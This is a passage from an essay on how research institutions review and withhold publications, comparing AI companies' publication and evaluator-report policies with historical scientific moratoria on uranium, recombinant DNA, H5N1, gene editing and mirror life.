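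ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind withheld sensitive details of Gemini, its main family of models, as any company might. But the article says DeepMind also withheld comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors and, in some cases, papers revealing vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, which it held back to avoid seeming "hostile". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions unpublished work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models.

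An unfavourable comparison isn't a trade secret, because a rival that reads it learns nothing about how to build Gemini. There can be an excellent safety reason to delay a paper on how to attack another company's model, since the company needs time to fix the flaw, but the scientists say DeepMind's reason was diplomatic. The difference would matter to the model's users, because a hazard reviewer would have made sure the other company heard about the flaw, whereas someone worried about seeming hostile might prefer to say nothing.

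One scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and for some the rules were a direct reason to leave. DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The scientists' complaint would apply equally to a ban imposed for safety, since researchers still couldn't show their work to future employers. A company that withholds papers for good reasons therefore needs another way to give their authors credit.

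Meta did something similar at FAIR, its basic research laboratory. In October 2025 The Information reported that researchers there now needed additional review before publishing, and that the change had upset Yann LeCun, the laboratory's founder. LeCun left Meta soon afterwards to start a company. He had other disagreements with Meta's direction, so his departure is weak evidence about the review's effect.

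The reported pressure at OpenAI did not come through a formal procedure. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had grown more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, told colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it was putting AI into the world. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it leaves an economist unsure whether an awkward finding is welcome. Without a formal refusal, the economist also has no decision to appeal or reasons to rebut.

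### What happens when one review serves three purposes

A company may properly protect its trade secrets, and its staff know this when they take the job. It may also decide what to say in its own name. These aims differ from hazard review in whom they protect, and they call for different cuts in Ines's paper:

| | Hazard | Trade secrets | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses if the paper appears | The water plant's customers | The company, if rivals copy it | The company, if the public thinks worse of it |
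| What a reviewer would cut | The recipe | Unpublished details of how the model was trained | The finding that the model is unsafe |
| When the reason lapses | When plants have a defence | When rivals know the method anyway | Perhaps after the next product launch, perhaps never |

The last row offers a practical check on the reason for a delay. Ines's panel imposed a six-month delay, the same length that DeepMind's scientists complained about. If the panel did so because of the hazard, it should be willing to end the delay early once plants can defend themselves, so if it still insists on the full six months, it probably had some other reason.

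When a company runs all three checks through one office and sends everyone the same letter, the reasons for its refusals are harder to believe. Suppose it withholds 20 papers a year, 4 because they are dangerous, 12 to protect trade secrets and 4 to avoid embarrassment. An author who knows only these totals should think there is a 20% chance that her paper was withheld because it was dangerous. Ines would put the chance higher because she knows what her recipe can do, but she also knows how embarrassing the paper is. Her colleagues haven't read it, so they have less reason than she does to trust the panel.

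Mixing purposes also damages trust in the other two checks. Dave and Dastin's sources described Google's older review for trade secrets as routine and complained instead about the new one. Researchers seem to accept secrecy rules that cover only secrets. But if "competitive sensitivity" also covers a table in which a rival's model scores better, as DeepMind's scientists alleged, an author has reason to doubt the next claim that a detail is secret. Carlini's email shows that legal review can lose trust in the same way. Some of the lawyers' corrections may have been sound, but they came with changes of tone, and he denounced them all together.

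The most serious harm to hazard review is that researchers become less candid. Ines might tell a panel of security specialists about her second dataset if she thought they would use the information only to prevent attacks. She has much less reason to tell an office that also protects product launches, however politely its staff treat her, because the dataset makes the company's model look even worse and could lead the office to stop the paper.

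A single office would be faster, and fewer people would see the recipe. In the surveys about IRBs, scientists wanted prompt review most, and three consecutive two-week reviews would take six weeks, twice the time Ines has before her deadline. But a company can get most of these benefits by taking in each paper once and sending it to the three sets of reviewers at the same time. It does need to keep their decisions separate. Each cut would be labeled with its purpose, and only the hazard panel could use the label "hazard".

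A research director who wanted to bury an embarrassing paper could pressure the hazard panel to falsely label it dangerous. An auditor could check for this by comparing papers that are equally dangerous but differ in how they reflect on the company. If the panel delays a paper describing an attack that works on the company's own model but clears one describing a similar attack on a competitor's model, it needs a good explanation.

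### When the authors are outside evaluators

In 2026 the argument turned to reports written by outside evaluators, whom AI companies had begun to let work inside their offices to assess how dangerous their models were. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two sources said the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Possible precautions included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

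The two sources said that both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October. Stan (2026) reports the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

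Another person told Reuters that, to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information that the company regards as valuable property, and that this had led to arguments and redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. A reader can't tell which of these reasons explains a redaction in a report.

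METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they could help other AI developers move faster.

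That reason could belong in two columns of the table above. Withholding the information protects Anthropic's lead, and it also protects the public if faster progress at other companies is dangerous. The company may sincerely hold both reasons, in which case no single label would be quite accurate. A workable rule would be to record both and let someone without a stake in the company decide whether the safety reason would be enough by itself.

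METR knew what Anthropic had removed and had negotiated the right to tell readers that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Such notices differ from report to report, so readers can tell a report that lost little from one that lost most of its best evidence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

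Ines's company could give its own authors the same right. Her paper would appear with a note that reviewers had removed a method for safety reasons and that her main result depended on it. Attackers would learn from the note that a method exists, so the panel might have to refuse even the note when the existence of an attack is itself secret. For most papers, the note would have few drawbacks, and it would stop the company from passing off an edited paper as the author's complete account. Under such a rule, readers of Google's paper on recommendation software would have known that a manager had asked for a positive tone.

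Evaluators have more leverage than Ines because companies want their endorsement, which is worth little if readers suspect the company edited it. But evaluators also depend on the companies, which can choose someone else next time. Experts told Reuters that without agreed standards or legislation, companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

### The freedom to object in public

A researcher who thinks her company is suppressing a paper for its own benefit may have no remedy except to say so publicly. Some DeepMind employees in London have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google, even after they leave. The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that staff wanted the clause removed because it could stop them from warning the public about AI. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens had joined an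 internal discussion of the clause, and that some of them compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that Google responded that it did not enforce the restriction against former employees and had changed its terms for new employees. It had not rewritten the older contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes an anonymous employee who concluded that, if the clause was unenforceable, it must be there "to basically intimidate people".

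The dispute intensified when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from DeepMind in October over Google's military work, spoke out despite the clause. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she had first written to her immediate colleagues, asked to discuss a contract with the Israeli government at a team meeting, and signed a petition to the chief executive with more than 600 others. A senior manager refused the discussion, and the petition did not stop a separate contract with the Pentagon. Liguori said she had been ready to lose her job, but being sued by Google was a different matter. In early November an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving.

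Liguori objected to how customers use Google's technology, and no reviewer had cut a paper of hers, but the clause still matters for hazard review. A promise not to enforce it protects researchers less than deleting it would, because a later executive could change the policy and a cautious researcher will plan for that. A hazard panel needs Ines to keep the recipe secret, but not to stay silent about whether the panel treated her fairly or whether the research director overruled it before a launch. A company can write a contract that requires secrecy about the recipe without requiring silence about the panel. If it requires both, outsiders can't learn anything about the panel from an absence of complaints.

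Some researchers have enough bargaining power to object anyway. Curi (2026) describes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* how a few scientists whom companies are desperate to keep have influenced policy at OpenAI and elsewhere. OpenAI's president dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation toward working with legislators, and it later backed a California bill on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions.

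More than 1,000 people backed a petition for "pacing the frontier". At Anthropic, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. If the allegation is true, a hazard panel would want the company to dismiss them. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is punishing leaks or dissent, and employees who already distrust their managers may assume it is punishing dissent.

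When researchers' influence depends on how hard they are to replace, some have more than others. A company may hesitate to refuse a paper by someone three competitors are trying to hire, while an intern gets the standard rejection letter. Managers who want to hear objections from everyone need a procedure that works for interns too.

### Peers, lawyers and publicists

Peers have large advantages as reviewers, though that doesn't mean everyone else should be excluded. They can tell whether Ines's recipe would work and whether it adds anything to what attackers already know. They can also suggest how to keep the defensive part of the paper without the dangerous part. If Posch's finding about shared values carries over from the police, Ines will be more willing to volunteer information to reviewers who share her values. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, AI researchers trusted scientific associations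 more than they trusted AI companies.

But a peer inside the company may work for a rival team. ITdaily reports that at DeepMind, teams working on commercial Gemini products get more resources than research teams do, so a reviewer from either side might have a stake in what the other publishes. A reviewer can also use the unpublished techniques they read about. Peers from other companies have no stake in Ines's promotion, but showing them unpublished work creates the same risk to trade secrets that made AI companies want to restrict evaluators.

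Peers also have a common interest in publishing. Reviewers submit papers too, and a strict one may expect strictness in return. Peers may also share blind spots, as in the case of the respected cancer researcher in Brooklyn who was sure that his injections were harmless. The employee petitions of 2026 are some evidence that peers wouldn't be too lenient, since many AI researchers evidently want their field to be more cautious, but signing a petition is easier than blocking a friend's paper.

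Lawyers notice legal problems that scientists miss. The researchers who extracted training data from language models were experts on those models, but that gave them no special knowledge of whether reproducing someone's personal details breaks European privacy law. A lawyer might also have warned Ron Fouchier early that Dutch export controls could apply to his influenza paper. Lawyers are also used to handling confidential material and to justifying a decision by citing a rule, which many scientific reviewers are not.

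The trouble is that a company's lawyer acts for the company, and its legal exposure can be a very poor guide to danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing the recipe creates a 1% chance of an attack that costs strangers $500 million, and that a court would make the company pay in only 2% of such cases:

Expected harm to strangers: 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million

Expected cost to the company: 0.02 × $5 million = $100,000

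Now suppose Ines's draft calls the company's model "dangerous", and the word creates a 5% chance of losing an unrelated lawsuit worth $10 million. The expected cost to the company is $500,000, so a lawyer who considers only the company's exposure should worry five times as much about the word as about the recipe. The lawyer would be doing the job well, but the company would be wrong to treat that job as hazard review.

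Lawyers may also make authors less candid in writing. A hazard panel wants Ines to describe the worst thing anyone could do with her work, but her answer could be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, so a careful lawyer might advise her to write less down. In some countries the law protects confidential communications with a lawyer, which could make it safer to be frank, but Ines would need to know whether the protection covered her form and whether the company could waive it without asking her.

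Communications staff have less to contribute, but they may notice that a press release would send thousands of people looking for an attack that would otherwise have interested a few specialists, or that the public will read a cautious finding as a prediction of disaster. They are not qualified to judge whether a finding is true, and their concern for reputation gives them a reason to want fewer alarming findings. The recommendation paper shows what can happen when such concerns shape the scientific text as well as the announcement.

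These strengths suggest giving each group a separate question:

| Reviewer | Question to decide | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Peers, with independent security specialists | Could this help someone cause serious harm? | Rivalry, or leniency toward fellow authors |
| Lawyers | Would publishing it break the law or a contract? | Treating embarrassment as liability |
| Communications staff | None. They advise on the announcement. | Changing the findings to improve the message |

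Under this arrangement, a lawyer could stop Ines's paper only by naming the law or contract it would break. The lawyer could raise a general worry that the paper might be quoted in court, but only as advice. The company would accept some extra legal risk, which its managers may think is too high. They could still refuse to put the company's name on the paper, provided they said so openly and let her publish the harmless parts under her own name.

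None of these cases shows whether authors accept a peer's refusal more readily than a lawyer's, because no company gave both kinds of reviewer the same paper. Gebru rejected objections that Dean presented as scientific, so an appeal to expertise is not enough when the author doubts the motive. Carlini complained about lawyers, but he might have been just as angry if a fellow scientist had made him change "concerns" to "considerations". The evidence from ethics boards is indirect. Scientists rate members' knowledge highly, and Stanford's researchers appreciated reviewers who could follow a technical answer, but those reviewers rarely refused anyone.

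A company could cheaply test whether researchers respond differently depending on who signs a refusal. It would show them the same refusal of the same imaginary paper, with the same reasons, and randomly vary whether two scientists in their field, the legal department or the communications office had signed it. Participants would then fill in a hazard form for a second imaginary project, one with an awkward detail that none of the questions cover. Counting how many mention the detail would be better than asking whether the decision was fair, which would measure only opinion.

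## Research moratoria that scientists started

Scientists who want their whole field to hold back have to persuade their colleagues, because they can't give orders as an employer can. Since the 1930s they have occasionally proposed a moratorium, which is an agreed and usually temporary halt to a defined kind of research, or asked colleagues not to publish certain results. In most of these cases researchers had work to lose, so the cases test willing compliance better than a questionnaire can.

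### Uranium papers, 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to make one. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart recounts that in 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in a few countries. Leading British physicists thought his ideas unworkable. His patent on them also made some suspect that he wanted money.

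Szilard tried again in New York in early 1939, after chemists and physicists discovered that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. When he suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In March, experiments at Columbia showed that splitting uranium does release neutrons. Fermi still believed that scientific morality required publication, but after a long discussion he said that this was a democracy and he would abide by the majority's wish. He asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

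Szilard's friends then proposed a wider scheme. Authors would send papers on the subject to journals as usual, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that they would do no harm. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The scheme had no end date and no penalties. A rival group in Washington and prominent British physicists agreed to it. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that secrecy would work.

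Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to an American letter that appeared in print before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who used the physicists' papers and later interviews, gives several more reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and thought the manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. His group also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact. If others broke it, the French would lose credit for their discoveries and perhaps the money to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics were behind the proposal. Weart thinks they might have found the proposal more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

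The scheme collapsed in early April, less than three weeks after Fermi agreed to wait. Later that month the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

A second attempt at self-censorship succeeded. War had stopped publication in France, Britain and Germany by the end of 1939, but American physicists were still free to publish. When Szilard asked the US government to act in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own, and now wanted Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper but complied when George Pegram, a respected senior colleague, asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly,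 gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

That June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium. They had not seen its connection with the uranium problem. Their colleagues' protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who was setting up a committee under the National Research Council. Journal editors agreed to send the committee papers on uranium. Its members circulated them by mail, cleared the harmless ones and withheld the rest. Within weeks, they controlled what American journals printed on the subject. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Official wartime secrecy later replaced this arrangement, and the *Physical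 Review* printed some of the papers in 1946.

Breit's committee was effectively a hazard review, and physicists ran it without the government. Any review that starts by asking authors whether their work is hazardous can miss papers like the Berkeley one, whose authors would have answered "no" in good faith.

### Recombinant DNA and influenza

By 1974 biologists could splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and other prominent biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the request covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

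The letter set no penalty for ignoring it, and many scientists protested. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes compliance as universal. Berg (1995) does too, while recalling widespread consternation about the restrictions, the reasons for them and the way his group had announced them. Berg was not a neutral witness, and neither account could include undiscovered breaches. The moratorium ended after seven months, when the conference, held at Asilomar in California, replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments.

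Some scientists gave up little by complying. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and both inventors had signed Berg's letter. The application didn't break their promise, because the letter didn't cover patents or most uses of the technique.

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might help the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between mammals. They included Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose papers the US biosecurity board had just advised journals to redact. Nobody formally enforced the pause, but there were no known breaches. The researchers extended it and declared it over after a year, though those with American funding had to wait for new federal rules. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of their work, but stopping was also in their own interest, since governments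 might otherwise have imposed stricter limits.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists who already had money for such work to pause voluntarily. It lifted the restriction in December 2017. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that a burst of papers followed immediately, as if work had continued in the background. The timing suggests that some work did continue, but scientists without federal money were free to carry on, and others may have been writing up old results. A funder can stop the work it pays for whether or not researchers accept its authority, but it has little power over researchers it doesn't fund.

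### Gene-edited babies

In March 2015, two groups of scientists responded to the prospect that someone would soon make heritable changes to a human embryo's genes. One group wanted to halt even laboratory research on this. The other, which included Berg, asked only that nobody try to produce a baby with such changes while society discussed the matter. That December, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to proceed until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. They set no date and appointed nobody to decide when society had agreed.

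In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. According to Zadeh, he had expected a Nobel Prize. Instead, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. It found that he and his colleagues had forged ethical review documents, a clear case of evasion. Several American scientists had known something of his plans, but none alerted the public. Some had tried to dissuade him privately, but private objections are not enough when a norm relies on colleagues to report breaches.

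After He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, Paul Berg and others called for a formal moratorium with a fixed term. It's unclear whether a moratorium would have stopped He, who already knew that most of his field opposed what he was doing.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it escaped, it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

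Some of the people who warned about mirror life had been leaders in the effort to create it, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. One of them, the biochemist Kate Adamala, shared about $4 million in American grants awarded for that work in 2019. She told Zadeh she had changed her mind gradually.

The campaigners ask that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would be safe. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists signed a statement supporting this position at a 2025 conference named after Asilomar, and that a UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders have said they won't fund attempts to make mirror organisms. But by February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who considered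 it a simple request. The United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* calls for a global forum to define "red lines", steps that nobody should take.

There are no known breaches of the moratorium on mirror life. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) reported that no research group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) confirmed that nobody had made one and estimated that scientists might manage it in 10 to 30 years. The lack of known breaches is weak evidence of compliance, because nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium.

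The mirror ribosome is a harder test. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version could produce long-lasting drugs cheaply, but it would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror bacterium. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists regard it as a red line. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, has spent a decade working towards a mirror ribosome and has warned against hasty bans. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it in a cell. At a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global rules. Zhu would lose far more from even a narrow ban on mirror ribosomes than most of the people who want one.

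Other scientists doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, told Zadeh that a mirror organism would struggle to find food and compete with natural ones. He also worries about what else scientists may prevent by acting 25 years early. Szilard had foreseen this difficulty in 1935, when he wrote that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late.

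### Why some restraints held

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't quickly agree to a pause, the letter asked governments to impose one. Thousands of people signed, including leading AI researchers, but no major company announced a pause. The letter is a useful contrast to the moratoria that worked because its terms resembled theirs.

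The table compares the scientists' proposals on seven features that might explain compliance. Several entries are judgement calls.

| Proposal | Did it hold? | Respected authors | Narrow scope | Stated end | Shared cost | Few laboratories | Visible breaches | Funders' backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, 1939 | No | Not in French eyes | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | No |
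| Uranium, 1940 (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| H5N1, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Gene-edited babies, 2015 | Until 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Untested | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Yes | Partly | Several |
| AI training, 2023 | No | Yes | Fairly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |

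Seven cases can't establish which features matter most, but they do rule out some simple answers. A restraint can hold without a stated end, as the 1940 one did. A stated end isn't enough either, even with respected authors and few laboratories, because the AI letter had all three. In the three restraints that held, rivals also shared the burden. Six months could determine whether an AI company led the market or followed it, and no company could be sure that the others would stop.

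The two uranium schemes make the best comparison, because they involved much the same science and many of the same people a year apart. By 1940 American physicists no longer had to fear that Joliot would publish first. Breit also had the journals' cooperation and, unlike Szilard, a position in the National Research Council. Because both the incentives and the proposer's standing had changed, the comparison can't separate their effects. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, credited the war. He told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

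The number of laboratories matters even when nearly everyone complies. Suppose each laboratory independently has a 2% chance of breaking a moratorium. The chance of at least one breach is about 10% with five laboratories and 98% with 200:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

Only a few laboratories could do the uranium or H5N1 experiments, but a great many could edit an embryo. He Jiankui could therefore have broken the norm even if almost every other researcher respected it.

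A ban on publishing is easier to police than a ban on research because violations are public, while a secret experiment may come to light only when it succeeds. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection would help to expose a breach, but only after someone had made the organism, and the campaigners believe that an escaped one would be impossible to remove.

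### Fairness or self-interest

Some of these features have little to do with procedural justice. When few laboratories do the work and breaches are easy to see, cheating is riskier and researchers can be more confident that others are complying. When funders back a moratorium, researchers who defy it risk losing funding. Lentzos wants the mirror-life campaign to concentrate on funders and publishers for this reason, though she concedes that they can stop only "legitimate progress".

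Funders can also make a procedure look less fair. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding research on biosecurity, including the risks of mirror life, in 2019, after someone in its own biosecurity group suggested looking into those risks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, also supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises much of the debate. The National Academies held a workshop on mirror life at that fund's request. A scientist whose work is at stake might reasonably want someone else to choose the speakers, even though these ties don't make the warning wrong and the foundation doesn't stand to profit from a ban.

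Scientists might follow a moratorium proposed by respected colleagues because, on the group-value account, people defer to trusted members of a group they care about. But Joliot's group seems to have wanted a famous name mainly as evidence that others would join. A letter from Fermi would have made the pact less risky for the French even if they had felt no duty to obey him.

Withholding research raises questions of distributive justice as well as incentives. Szilard saw that equal restrictions could be unfair. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Fermi made a similar sacrifice, but he already had a Nobel Prize. Szilard told the government that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves deserved compensation, perhaps extra salary. The official committee he wrote to did almost nothing about secrecy.

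Fermi's conduct is the best evidence here for procedural justice. He twice complied with secrecy that he thought was wrong, first because he had lost a fair argument among colleagues and then because a man he respected asked him to. He faced no penalty for publishing, which would have been in his interest. This is only one person's conduct, and the first account of it comes from Szilard's memory, but it is close to what a hazard panel would want from Ines.

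The 1974 moratorium is more ambiguous. Most of the scientists it affected had no say in Berg's letter, and many resented how his group had announced it, yet they complied, which seems to count against the importance of voice. But the letter promised a conference before anyone made lasting rules, so those who complied were also waiting to be heard.

The people who wrote these restrictions were often restricting themselves. Fouchier and Kawaoka had what Thibaut and Walker called decision control, since they helped decide when the pause began and ended. Ines has no such power over her panel. The success of the H5N1 pause therefore doesn't show that researchers would have accepted the same year-long delay from a company committee.

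### The failures nobody remembers

Lists of moratoria make voluntary restraint look easier than it is, because a proposal that fails usually leaves little trace. Suppose scientists had proposed 40 moratoria and 8 had held. If historians remembered every success but only 4 of the 32 failures, they would see a success rate of 67% when the true rate was 20%:

8 ÷ (8 + 4) ≈ 0.67

8 ÷ 40 = 0.20

Many forgotten proposals may also have had eminent authors and a narrow scope. If so, these features explain much less about why some moratoria succeeded than they appear to when only the successes are considered.

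An early warning about mirror life had little effect. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland notes that scientists writing in *Science* in 1992 warned that mirror organisms would resist attack from normal life, and urged anyone planning to make one to think carefully first. Public funders in the United States, China and Europe later supported steps towards making them. Few people would now mention the 1992 warning if the 2024 campaign had not revived the subject. Historians would probably also have overlooked Szilard's 1935 proposal if he had been wrong about chain reactions.

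A moratorium may also appear successful only because nobody was about to do what it prohibits. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. An observer who looked only at OpenAI's conduct might have concluded that it was complying with the open letter, but it had never agreed to do so.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

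Asilomar is the usual model for scientific self-restraint, but its critics object to who attended and what they discussed. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. By Time's count, 134 scientists attended. Lawyers came too, but nobody represented the people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for considering the consequences of their work, but complained that they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

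Some scientists had the opposite complaint. James Watson, who had helped to prepare Berg's letter, told colleagues that they were postponing research because of "unknown and unquantifiable dangers". Zadeh quotes him as saying later that he would rather eat bacteria carrying recombinant DNA than let a neighbour's dog lick him. Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than many had feared, and the American government relaxed its rules within a few years. This supports Watson's view of the risk, but nobody could have been sure of it in 1974, and the moratorium lasted only seven months.

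The organisers had a practical defence for their narrow agenda. They had less than four days to agree on rules that working scientists would follow, and a debate about redesigning humanity might have prevented any agreement. But the narrow scope that probably helped researchers comply also kept out the questions that mattered most to other people. The scientists' willingness to comply doesn't show that they had the right to settle the matter for everyone else.

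Outsiders might not have been as obstructive as scientists feared. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied them. After several months, the panel recommended allowing the work with some extra precautions. When the genetic alteration of human beings, which scientists at Asilomar had set aside, became an issue again in 2015, scientists still had no agreed way to find out what the public would accept.

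The mirror-life campaigners have talked more about the public, but it is not clear that the public has had much more influence. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a workshop where more than 125 participants considered how public dialogue could develop alongside the science. The participants did not debate whether such work should ever take place, which may be the question outsiders most want to answer. At a talk on mirror life that Zadeh attended at a large synthetic biology fair in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience said in a poll that they had heard of the subject only briefly or not at all.
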